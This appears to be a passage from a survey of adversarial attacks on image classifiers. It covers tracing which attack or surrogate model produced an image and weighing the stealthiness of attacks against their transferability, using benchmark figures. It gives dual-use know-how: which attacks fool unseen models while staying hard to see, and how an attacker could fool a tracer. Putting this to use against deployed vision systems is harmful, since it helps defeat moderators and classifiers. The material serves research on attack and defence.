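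Real attackers also combine techniques, but the benchmark's tracer has no category for a combination such as DI with momentum. It would have to label such an image "DI", "MI" or something else, and it's unclear which label should count as correct.

### Recovering the perturbation first

A tracer that receives only the adversarial image has to detect a perturbation much weaker than the photograph it was added to. Suppose the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 levels and the perturbation has an RMS of 10. The perturbation then accounts for about 4% of the variance in the image. At an RMS of 5, it accounts for about 1%. Subtracting the original photograph would isolate the perturbation, but usually only the attacker has the original.

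Nicholson and Emanuele get around this with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. They compress the adversarial image and subtract the result from the uncompressed version. The difference, which they call a fingerprint, estimates the perturbation. If a pixel was 120 in the original and 124 after the attack, and compression turns it into 121, the fingerprint at that pixel is +3, close to the true +4. But compression also changes details the attacker never touched, such as hair and grass, so the fingerprint also contains traces of the picture.

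The task's 17 categories were four attacks (FGSM, two forms of PGD, and Square) at four bounds each, plus a patch attack. Given the true perturbation, a ResNet-50 identified the correct category 99.4% of the time. With fingerprints from JPEG, its accuracy was 85.1%, and the compression level made little difference. A more elaborate method, which reconstructs the picture from a random sample of its pixels, did no better than using the adversarial image directly.

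Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, had earlier trained a neural network to do the subtraction. It works in three steps:

1. A reconstruction network turns the adversarial image into an estimate of the clean one.
2. The system subtracts that estimate from the adversarial image.
3. A ResNet-18 receives the difference together with the adversarial image and names the attack.

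The reconstruction network is trained to produce an image that is close to the clean one, both in its pixels and in another network's features, and that an ordinary classifier labels correctly. Training also favours reconstructions that help the ResNet-18 identify the attack. The network can therefore learn to put patterns in the estimated perturbation that help identify the attack, even if they don't match the true perturbation. This may be why the estimate sometimes worked better than the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 images, the tracer recognised DeepFool 75.3% of the time with the estimate and 64.0% with the true perturbation.

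Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *PRAT* on a larger collection of more than 180,000 adversarial images, made with 13 attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. Their reconstruction network combines convolutional layers, which pick up local texture, with a transformer, which compares distant parts of the picture. They divided the original photographs into training and test sets before running the attacks, so no scene appears in both.

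| Study | Categories | Adversarial image alone | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 attacks and clean images | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 5 attacks and clean images | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 17 combinations of attack and bound | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 attacks | 73.2% | 80.1% | not reported |

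The rows aren't directly comparable, because naming one of 13 attacks can be easier than naming one of five. Four of the 13 attacks in *PRAT* are ordinary distortions (random noise, blur, black and white specks, and reduced contrast), and the tracer scored close to 100% on them. If it got all four right every time, its average on the other nine attacks was about 71%. Most of its confusion was among DeepFool, NewtonFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which all look for very small perturbations.

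Comparisons within each row are more informative. Estimating the perturbation raised accuracy in every case, by 7 to 37 points. The tracer in the transfer benchmark seems to have worked from the image alone, and its 60% accuracy is in line with the other image-only results, so that figure probably understates what a well-equipped investigator could do. PI's low score may reflect a weak tracer as much as a real similarity between PI, NI and MI.

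An investigator with access to the attacked classifier can also look for evidence in its internal filters. Souri and colleagues measured which filters contributed most unusually to the classifier's errors. PGD mainly affected the last layers and DeepFool the earlier ones, while a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with an L∞ cap affected nearly all layers. These results are averages over a whole test set, so they don't show that an investigator could identify the attack behind a single image this way.

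### Smaller bounds, compression and unfamiliar attacks

A tighter norm bound makes an attack harder to trace. Ambati and colleagues recognised 94.5% of FGSM's images at ε = 16 but 74.9% at ε = 2. Nicholson and Emanuele found the same tendency. When they added four more versions of PGD with small, closely spaced L2 bounds, accuracy with JPEG fingerprints fell from 85% to 72%, while accuracy with the true perturbation fell only from 99% to 97%. This suggests that the fingerprints had lost differences that were still present in the perturbations.

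Compression is a more practical worry, since many websites compress every uploaded picture, and none of these accuracies was measured on images that had already been compressed this way. The JPEG fingerprint would be especially affected, because it consists of whatever compression removes. If a website has already compressed the image at a similar quality, compressing it again changes very little, so the fingerprint is close to zero everywhere. Broad patterns like CDA's should survive compression better than PGD's fine grain.

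An unfamiliar attack is harder still to trace, because the tracer can only choose from the categories it was trained on. Ambati and colleagues trained their system on some attacks and tested whether it could identify the family of attacks left out of training. The three families were attacks that use the model's gradient, attacks that use only its decisions, and universal attacks, which add one perturbation to many images. The tracer was right 57.2% of the time. A tracer that always answered "gradient" would score 46% if the unfamiliar attacks had the same mix as the full set of 13, six of which use gradients. That is a fairer baseline than the 33% expected from random guessing.

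These studies also didn't test attackers who try to mislead the tracer. Nicholson and Emanuele say they left such adaptive attacks out. An attacker who can download the tracer could try to fool it like any other classifier, by adding a term to the attack's objective that rewards images that the tracer labels "FGSM". Tracers are neural networks that respond to faint patterns, so there is no obvious reason they should resist this better than other networks do. Traceback results therefore apply to attackers who aren't trying to hide which attack they used.

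### Inferring the source model

A perturbation also depends on the model the attacker used. PGD follows the signs of that model's gradient, so attacks on two models with different gradients perturb the same photograph differently. In a transfer attack, this could let an investigator learn something about the surrogate model, which the attacker never reveals.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tested this with 135 small image classifiers. They built them from every combination of five architectures and three options for each of three other properties:

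- the kernel size, which is the width of the windows that a convolutional layer scans;
- the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies to its internal values;
- the weight sparsity, which is the share of the network's internal connections that its designer has removed.

They attacked these models with seven types of attack and trained a small network to infer each property from the resulting images. As in the other studies, a second network first estimated the perturbation. The table shows the average accuracy over the three properties for one architecture, ResNet9, on CIFAR-10. The L∞ attacks were capped at 8. Random guessing gives 33%.

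| Attack | Adversarial image alone | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD (L∞) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square (L∞) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

The more an attack relies on the model's gradient, the more its perturbation reveals about the model. FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack use the gradient directly. NES estimates it from the model's answers to many queries. Square tries random changes and keeps those that help, so even its true perturbation contains little information about the model. The first column shows how hard a small perturbation can be to detect. The network did barely better than guessing when given the images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it was almost always right when given the true perturbation.

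These are averages for one property at a time. If the errors for PGD were independent, an accuracy of 83% on each property would mean getting all three right about 57% of the time, far above the 3.7% expected from guessing among 27 models. But the investigator needs models like the attacker's in the training set, and the attacker may use something quite different from these 135. Accuracy also dropped when the type of attack was new. A network trained on L∞ attacks did reasonably well on other L∞ attacks but poorly on L2 attacks. Training on a mixture of types helped with every attack except Square.

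The source model of a transfer attack can be harder to identify when the images transfer well. Yao and colleagues ran PGD on each of the 27 versions of ResNet9 and recorded how well the images fooled the other 26 and how often the investigator's network mistook one source for another. Changing the activation function from ReLU to a smoother one made transfer harder, and the network rarely confused those models. Models that differed only in sparsity were easy to transfer between and easy to confuse.

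PGD builds a perturbation from a model's gradient, so it produces nearly the same perturbation on two models with nearly the same gradient. That perturbation fools either model, and an investigator can't tell from it which one the attacker had. Techniques that make a perturbation less dependent on one surrogate, such as input augmentation, should also make the surrogate harder to infer. The experiment used plain PGD, so it didn't test this prediction.

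Most of what identifies an attack algorithm appears to carry over from one source model to another. When Ambati and colleagues trained a tracer on attacks against one classifier and tested it on attacks against another, its accuracy fell by only 2 to 7 points.

A company that distributes many copies of one model could make attacks traceable by giving each customer a copy with the same accuracy but a deliberately different gradient. Because the perturbation depends on the gradient, an attack computed on one copy should fool that copy more strongly than the others, and the company could run a suspicious image through all of them to find the source. An attacker who obtains several copies could defeat this scheme by computing a perturbation that works on all of them, which should leave much less evidence of any single copy.

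### Whether a traceable attack is less stealthy

Zhao and colleagues use traceback as a measure of stealthiness, assuming that an attack is less stealthy if it is easier to trace. But their test contained no clean photographs, so it measured how much the attacks differ from each other, not whether they differ from clean photographs.

Tracing accuracy doesn't measure whether people can see an attack. If all 24 attacks added exactly the same bright, obvious noise, no tracer could tell them apart. Its accuracy would be 4.2%, the level of chance, and by this measure the attacks would be as stealthy as possible, even though anyone could see that something was wrong with the images. If each attack instead added its own pattern, too faint for anyone to see, the right tracer could identify the attack behind every image, but a moderator would still let them all through.

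The score also depends on which other attacks are in the test. PI is hard to trace partly because MI and NI are among the possible answers. If three attacks are impossible to tell apart, a tracer gets each of them right a third of the time. If two of them were removed from the test, the score of the third could rise to 100% without any change to its images, so the score can't be a measure of the attack's stealthiness.

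A weaker version of the inference does hold. Suppose a program labels 90% of A's images and 10% of B's as "attack A". The share of clean photographs of the same kind that it labels "attack A" must differ from at least one of those two figures by 40 points or more. The program therefore already separates at least one of the two attacks from clean photographs, without any training for that purpose. If it labels 10% of the clean photographs "attack A", for example, it detects A fairly well but can't distinguish B's images from clean ones.

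If a tracer can tell two attacks apart, at least one of them must be distinguishable from clean photographs, though this doesn't show which of them a detector would catch. A low traceback score doesn't show whether either attack is distinguishable from clean photographs, since two attacks can be obvious in the same way.

Souri and colleagues did include a clean category, and their results show how far tracing and detection can diverge. On CIFAR-10, the tracer that received only the image recognised 73.5% of PGD's images but just 12.0% of the clean ones. It attributed the other 88% to some attack, so it would have been useless as a detector. Part of the reason may be that the clean images were outnumbered. The six categories can't have been the same size, because their average accuracy is 51% while the overall accuracy is 57.5%. With the estimated perturbation, the tracer recognised 100% of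 the clean images. The adversarial images were the same in both tests, so a poor detection result can come from the tracer and doesn't prove that the images are stealthy.

Other researchers keep the two tasks apart. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) defines detection as deciding whether an arbitrary image contains an adversarial perturbation, and treats recognising PGD-like attacks as a separate task for forensic work. The tasks even reward different evidence. A detector benefits from whatever attacks have in common, and a tracer needs the features that distinguish them. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents a detector that analyses a classifier's internal activity as it processes an image, reports that different attacks cause a shared type of disturbance. That would be useful for catching them and useless for naming them. (The detector had trained on every attack family in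 that test, so the result says little about new ones.)

### What an investigator gains from a traceback

Traceback is still useful to someone who already knows or strongly suspects that an image is adversarial. It can help them choose a defence. Of the two purifiers in the transfer benchmark, NRP works better against CDA and DiffPure against PGD, so a service that could tell these attacks apart could run the more effective purifier. Knowing which of the three families in *PRAT* an attack belongs to can also suggest what access the attacker had. A gradient-based attack means that the attacker had the internal parameters of either the target or a surrogate model. Yao and colleagues propose switching to a model whose properties differ from those of the inferred surrogate, because the attack should transfer to it less well.

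As with a detector's alarms, the share of a tracer's labels that are correct depends on how common each attack is. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 adversarial images, 50 of them made with PI. If the tracer recognises 30% of the PI images and mislabels 3% of the others as PI, it will label about 43 images "PI", and about 15 of those labels will be correct. The tracer's perfect score for generative attacks means that it missed none of their images, but some of the images it labelled "CDA" may still have come from other attacks.

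Identifying the attack also doesn't identify the attacker. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* expresses hope that such signals will help link attacks to particular groups, and Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that the threat of attribution could deter people. But the code for most of these attacks is public, so thousands of people could have run the same one with the same default settings. An unusual combination, such as a rare attack with an odd bound and a surrogate that few people use, would be better evidence. If the same combination turned up in two incidents, an investigator would have a reason to look for other links between them.

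## Weighing stealthiness against transferability

An attacker using a transfer attack wants an image that escapes the observer's notice and also fools a model the attacker has never seen. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that these two goals may conflict. Dai and colleagues reply that the conflict comes from comparing attacks at the same ε and mostly disappears when attacks are compared at the same success rate. Both groups have good data, but they are partly answering different questions.

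### The case for a trade-off

The table gives success rates on four target models at ε = 16, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. LPIPS stands in for visibility.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.175 |
| AA | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% | 0.246 |
| MI | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 0.290 |
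| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 0.176 |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% | 0.225 |
| RFA | 77.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 0.226 |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 0.250 |
| CDA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 0.337 |

PGD's images look best but fool the transformer least often. FIA and CDA fool it far more often, with success rates of 62% and 82%.

The pattern was similar on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. PGD changed the top label for 55 of 100 images, CDA for 86, and GAPF for 94. In the benchmark's user study, ten graduate students rated the generative attacks lowest for visual quality, though all their comparisons used only ten photographs.

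There are three plausible reasons why attacks that transfer better should be easier to see.

One reason transferable perturbations may be easier to notice is that they have to change something several models rely on. FIA, for example, runs the surrogate on 30 randomly masked copies of the photograph and averages the gradients at a middle layer. Features that still matter after the masking are probably important to the object itself, and FIA disrupts those. Attacks on a middle layer transferred best, and attacks on the last layer did much worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the last layer being too specific to one model. The features that models share include textures and parts of objects, which people see too. Disrupting them may take a coordinated change over a whole region, which is easier to notice than scattered faint noise.

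Another reason is that a larger change fools more models, and some attacks make larger changes than others under the same cap. Raising the cap, ε, from 8 to 16 increased the success rate of every attack in the benchmark on all four targets. On the transformer, PGD's success rate rose from 12.7% to 21.2%, and CDA's from 15.9% to 82.1%.

The third reason is that a perturbation fitted closely to one surrogate exploits that model's quirks, which other models may not have. A perturbation that avoids this tends to be coarser or less specific to the photograph, so fur or grass conceals it less well. The surrogate doesn't have to be a good classifier for its attacks to transfer. IAA modifies ResNet-50 so heavily that it labels only 34.9% of the clean test photographs correctly, yet attacks computed on the modified version fool DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time. Attacks computed on the original, which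 labels all of those photographs correctly, fool it 79.6% of the time.

### How strong the trade-off is

Zhao and colleagues say that imperceptibility correlates negatively with transferability across their attacks. One can check this by ranking all 25 rows of the benchmark by success on the transformer and by each quality metric. A positive correlation here means more successful attacks look worse.

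| Metric | Rank correlation with success on the transformer |
|---|---|
| FID | 0.73 |
| PSNR | 0.51 |
| ΔE | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.07 |

With 25 rows, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. So success correlates moderately with the average size of the change and with colour, weakly at best with LPIPS, and not at all with SSIM. FID has the strongest correlation, but it relies on a classifier's features, so it partly measures success a second time.

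Individual attacks show that stealthiness and transferability are only loosely related. DI fools DenseNet-121 far more often than PGD does, even though the two score almost the same on every quality metric except FID. DI also beats MI on all four targets while scoring better on PSNR, SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS. AA scores worse than PGD on every quality metric and also fools DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 less often. Zhao and colleagues attribute AA's poor transfer to its loss, which targets the surrogate's features and leaves out the usual cross-entropy term.

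Thirteen of the attacks (counting the second version of RFA) fool DenseNet-121 at least 95% of the time, and their LPIPS scores range from 0.176 for DI to 0.400 for BIA. An attack evidently doesn't have to look bad to succeed often on that target.

DI's main drawback is that it takes more computing time than PGD. In each round, it computes gradients on five randomly resized copies of the image, so 50 rounds take 250 gradient computations, compared with 50 for PGD. Using more copies improves transferability further. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, DI's success rate rose from 65% with one copy to 76% with twenty.

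Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's advantage over similar attacks to the variety of its copies, which they measure by how much each random change moves the classifier's score for the correct category. This measure is 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI, 0.0004 for SI and 0.0001 for VT. This fits DI's first place, but VT transfers better than SI on all four targets despite its lower variety, so variety can't be the only factor.

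Transferability also depends on the target model. RFA is second only to CDA on the transformer but does slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Testing only against convolutional networks could therefore make RFA's larger changes look wasted, while testing only against a transformer would make them look very effective.

At a fixed bound, attacks that transfer better therefore tend to be less stealthy, but there are large exceptions. An unfamiliar attack with a high success rate may have visible perturbations, but judging its stealthiness still requires looking at the images.

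### Comparing attacks at equal success

Dai and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a fixed perturbation bound, ε. In their tests at ε = 16, the average success rate was 32% for PGD, 43% for MI, 57% for DI and 96% for OPS. PGD's images may look cleaner only because the attack succeeds less often. If a stronger attack used an ε low enough to bring its success rate down to 32%, its images would look better than they do at ε = 16.

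To test this, they ran each attack at values of ε from 2 to 32 and recorded its success rate and quality metrics. Plotting success against a metric gives a curve for each attack. The curves show how the attacks compare in image quality at the same success rate, or in success rate at the same quality score. The best results from all the attacks form a Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means giving up some of the other.

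The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% at much smaller values of ε, where they scored better than PGD on the quality metrics. Dai and colleagues conclude that PGD appears stealthy only because the bound was fixed.

Attacks can need very different values of ε to reach the same success rate. To succeed about 50% of the time, MI needed ε = 22, while MDCSMEF, which combines adaptive step sizes with gradients averaged over points near the current image, needed only 6. If each attack's average change to the image is the same fraction of ε as it is at ε = 16, that change is about 16 levels for MI and about 4 for MDCSMEF. The choice of quality metric hardly matters when the gap is this wide.

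The transfer benchmark supports the same point, because Zhao and colleagues ran every attack at both ε = 8 and ε = 16. Compare PGD with FIA:

| Attack | Success on the transformer | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher) | LPIPS (lower) | FID (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 16 | 21.2% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| FIA, ε = 16 | 61.8% | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| FIA, ε = 8 | 26.2% | 31.9 | 0.833 | 0.086 | 85.8 |

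At the same ε, PGD is stealthier than FIA on every metric in the table. But FIA at ε = 8 fools all four targets, including the transformer, more often than PGD does at ε = 16, and its images score better on every metric except FID. An attacker who needs to fool the transformer about a fifth of the time would therefore get cleaner images from FIA, possibly with an even smaller ε.

NAA, IAA, GAPF and the second version of RFA, all at ε = 8, also beat PGD at ε = 16 on all four targets and on every quality metric except FID, so the result doesn't depend on choosing FIA. These data strongly support the objection because they come from a different research group, whose results Dai and colleagues were criticising.

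Dai and colleagues also used equal success to test three attacks that other researchers had designed to be both stealthy and transferable. PS Attack estimates in advance how much each part of a picture can change before people notice. CAME uses maps of the regions that classifiers rely on to decide where to put the perturbation, and TESSER smooths it. The surrogate in this test was a vision transformer, because TESSER works only with that type of model. At a success rate of around 63%, the scores were:

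| Attack | LPIPS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |

LPIPS varies more than sevenfold at the same success rate. The strength of OPS probably explains most of its lead, since adding ST, Dai and colleagues' own addition to existing attacks, improved LPIPS by only 7% on average for attacks on this surrogate at ε = 16. A strong general attack with a small ε can apparently beat attacks designed for stealth.

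Even when two attacks succeed equally often, we still have to choose a stealthiness metric. CAME is slightly better than TESSER on LPIPS and clearly worse on NIQE, so the choice of attack depends on whether the observer has the original image.

### Limits of the objection

For any single attack, more success still means worse image quality. In the benchmark, going from ε = 8 to ε = 16 raised success on every target and worsened all five quality metrics, for every attack. Dai and colleagues say that the trade-off isn't intrinsic, and they are right that a stronger attack doesn't have to look worse than a weaker one. But better attacks only reduce the loss of quality. The Pareto frontier slopes too, since an attacker who already has the best available attack can only get more success by accepting worse images.

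Stronger attacks also probably don't always look better at equal success rates. CDA is the strongest attack on the transformer at ε = 16. At ε = 8, it succeeds 15.9% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.103. Linear interpolation between PGD's results at the two bounds gives it a success rate of about 16.0% at the same LPIPS, so CDA has no advantage at that level. On DenseNet-121, the same calculation gives PGD about 64%, compared with 45% for CDA. CDA's advantage appears only with larger perturbations.

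BIA is a similar case. At ε = 16, it fools the transformer more than twice as often as PGD. But BIA at ε = 8 has about the same LPIPS as PGD at ε = 16 (0.161 and 0.175), and it does slightly worse on three of the four targets.

When curves cross like this, one attack can be better at 20% success and another at 80%. Comparing attacks at a single success rate could therefore mislead in the same way as comparing them at a single ε. Dai and colleagues avoid this by showing whole curves for five of their base attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. None of those attacks trains a generator or changes the surrogate model, so the results don't cover attacks like CDA or RFA.

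Some comparisons need more than two values of ε. MI at ε = 8 has a lower success rate than PGD at ε = 16 on all four targets, so MI would need an ε between 8 and 16 to match it. Linear interpolation between MI's two results gives an LPIPS of about 0.155 at PGD's success rate on the transformer and about 0.229 on DenseNet-121. PGD's own LPIPS is 0.175, so MI would be stealthier on the transformer and less stealthy on DenseNet-121. But success usually levels off as ε grows, which would lower both estimates and might reverse the second result, so only tests at intermediate values of ε could settle the comparison.

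Another weakness is that Dai and colleagues include the surrogate in their average success rate. The average covers eight models, the surrogate and seven targets, a mix they acknowledge. If PGD always fools the surrogate, its 32% average means that it fools the targets only (8 × 32 − 100) / 7 ≈ 22% of the time. The same correction lowers OPS only from 96.1% to about 95.5%.

Including the surrogate in the average can distort the matching. Suppose two attacks both average 50%, but one fools the surrogate every time and the other fools it 70% of the time, as could happen at a small ε. Their average success rates on the targets alone would be 42.9% and 47.1%. The comparison would treat them as equally transferable even though the second transfers better. Leaving the surrogate out of the average would fix this. The comparison of PGD with FIA above avoids the problem because Zhao and colleagues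 report each target separately.

Nobody in this debate has asked people to compare images from attacks with equal success rates. The students in the transfer benchmark compared images at the same ε, and Dai and colleagues used only metrics, which they list as a limitation. If one attack needs an ε of 6 and another needs 22 to reach the same success rate, people would very likely agree with the metrics. When two attacks need similar values of ε but produce different patterns, such as fine grain and smooth shading, the metrics are much less reliable.

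A real attacker may also be unable to set ε for exactly 50% success, as the comparison assumes. That requires knowing how often the attack fools the target, and in a transfer attack the attacker doesn't query the target. An attacker who sets ε too low may fail without finding out. Many would choose a larger ε to be safe, and their images would look worse than those in the equal-success comparison.

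### Removing changes that add little to success

At a fixed bound, part of the trade-off seems avoidable, because some of the changes that push the perturbation towards the bound don't help to fool the target. Dai and colleagues designed ST to remove some of these unhelpful changes.

ST penalises the largest change in the image. In practice, it keeps a running correction for each colour value, which grows where the change stays large and drops to zero where the change is small. In each round, the attack subtracts this correction from its step, which pulls back the values furthest from the original.

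Adding ST to MI at ε = 16 cut LPIPS by 31%, while average success rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Success also rose for five of the other six attacks tested and fell by less than half a point for the sixth, OPS. This suggests that the part of the perturbation ST removed made the images look worse but contributed little to the attacks' success.

Dai and colleagues compared MI with ST against MI alone at smaller values of ε. At similar image quality, MI with ST succeeded more often, which suggests that ST does more than lower ε. ST also reduced the ε that MI needs for 50% success from 22 to 20. For MDCSMEF, that value was 6 with or without ST, so strong attacks may gain less from ST.

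The best form of the penalty depends on the observer. Dai and colleagues also tried penalising the L1 norm of the perturbation, which discourages all changes, not just the largest. This gave a worse LPIPS (0.241 against 0.198) but a much better NIQE (7.68 against 10.36), and lowered the success rate by less than two points. It might be the better choice when the observer has no original to compare with.

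### Attacks designed for both goals

An attacker can't see how the target responds, but can use other models as stand-ins. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) uses stand-ins to choose a separate bound, ε, for each photograph. Some photographs need only a small change to be mislabelled, so using the same ε for all of them would degrade those photographs more than necessary.

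The attacker first divides the available models into a training group and a validation group, then works through increasing bounds:

1. Run an existing attack on the training group with a small bound, such as ε = 4.
2. Give the result to the validation group and read off the probability of the correct category.
3. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, stop and use this image.
4. Otherwise, continue from this image with the next bound (8, 12, 16 and finally 20).

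The validation models must differ from the training models. Otherwise, almost any small perturbation would fool them, and the process would stop too early, with an image that fails on the real target.

The researchers tested this with a combination of DI, TI and MI, and compared it with the same combination at a fixed bound. At 80% success on an unseen model, the adaptive version scored up to 43% higher on a measure of how small the perturbations were. When the two versions had the same score on that measure, the adaptive version's success rate was up to 16 percentage points higher. Matching the versions on one measure and comparing them on the other is a better design than comparing at one ε, and the researchers used it several years before Dai and colleagues' paper.

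However, the measure favors adaptive bounds. It averages 1/ε over the images that fool the target, so a few very small bounds can raise the score a lot. Two images with bounds of 4 and 20 score (0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.15, the same as two images with bounds of about 6.7. A person may easily spot the noise in the image with a bound of 20 but miss it in the two with bounds of 6.7. Equal scores therefore don't mean that the noise is equally hard to notice, and part of the reported gain may come from this averaging.

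In these experiments, Liu, Zhang and Zhang also used the target model to choose the stopping threshold, picking the value that gave the best results on it. They argue that this takes few queries, but a pure transfer attack would make none.

Their entry in a 2021 competition is better evidence, because contestants had no access to the models they attacked. Human referees scored the quality of each successful image from 1 to 5 and gave no credit if the content had changed. The adaptive attack came first among 1,559 teams. It beat the runners-up by 24% on average quality but by only 4.6% on the final score, which combines quality with success. If both figures compare it with the same entry, and few images lost credit for changed content, the winner must have succeeded about 16% less often than that entry. It seems to have won by accepting a lower success rate in exchange for better image quality.

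The same method also works with attacks that have no norm bound. One version, GA-DMI-FSA, changes a picture's style (its colours and textures) by adjusting the average and spread of a neural network's features, then turning the features back into an image. It fooled an unseen model on 58.3% of images, compared with 12.4% for the white-box style attack it builds on. It also fooled models trained to resist small perturbations. One of these correctly classified 78.7% of the images from the adaptive noise attack but only 47.8% of those from GA-DMI-FSA.

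Liu, Zhang and Zhang justify the larger changes by noting that a defender normally doesn't have the original for comparison. Observers in Fazlija and colleagues' study didn't have it either, and GA-DMI-FSA still clearly failed the equivalence test. Evidently, keeping a picture's content the same isn't enough to hide the change, even from people who can't see the original.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, instead try to keep the whole perturbation as small as possible. Their attack uses the equations of a diffusion model without its neural network. It mixes the photograph with fixed random noise, then removes the noise over many steps. At each step it alters the noise slightly in a direction that misleads the classifier, so the result is an adversarial image close to the original.

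The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 99.9% with a PSNR of 49.7 dB, which is far cleaner than anything in the transfer benchmark. But that is a white-box result. When Li and colleagues used ResNet-50 as a surrogate and tested the images on other models, they got these results:

| Attack | MobileNet-V2 | Inception-v3 | VGG-19 | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
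| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 18.3% | 22.6% | 15.1% | 51.8 | 0.0005 |
| PerC-AL | 22.4% | 23.8% | 17.4% | 46.4 | 0.0029 |
| AdvAD, 100 steps | 23.5% | 24.9% | 19.9% | 46.0 | 0.0026 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 41.4% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 33.5 | 0.0517 |
| AdvAD, 10 steps | 44.3% | 37.6% | 42.9% | 34.6 | 0.0547 |

The number of steps affects this trade-off much as ε does. Fewer steps make each change stronger, which raises the attack's success on other models but lowers image quality. Li and colleagues note a clear negative correlation between stealthiness and transferability.

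The table compares attacks at roughly equal image quality, which is a sensible alternative to comparing them at equal success rates. AdvAD with 100 steps roughly matches PerC-AL in quality and transfers slightly better, but that advantage mostly disappears when MobileNet-V2 is the surrogate. Some of the 15% to 25% success rates in the first three rows may come from mistakes the models would make anyway, and the table has no row for clean photographs to show how many. It is therefore hard to say how much these very faint perturbations transfer.

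Li and colleagues suggest that the best compromise is the number of steps at which their success and image-quality curves cross, which is 50 for ResNet-50 and 25 for MobileNet-V2. But the two curves have different units, so the crossing point depends on how the axes are scaled. An attacker would do better to decide how much visibility the observer will tolerate and then look for the highest success within that limit.

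The comparison also leaves out strong transfer attacks. On VGG-19, AdvAD with 10 steps beats PGD by 7 points at about the same LPIPS. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 8, DI beats PGD by about 42 points. It fools VGG-19 on 92.6% of images and PGD on 50.7%, with LPIPS scores of 0.062 and 0.058. The two studies' settings differ, so these leads aren't directly comparable, but DI's is large enough that anyone proposing a stealthy transfer attack should test it against DI at a small ε, as well as against PGD and other stealthy attacks.
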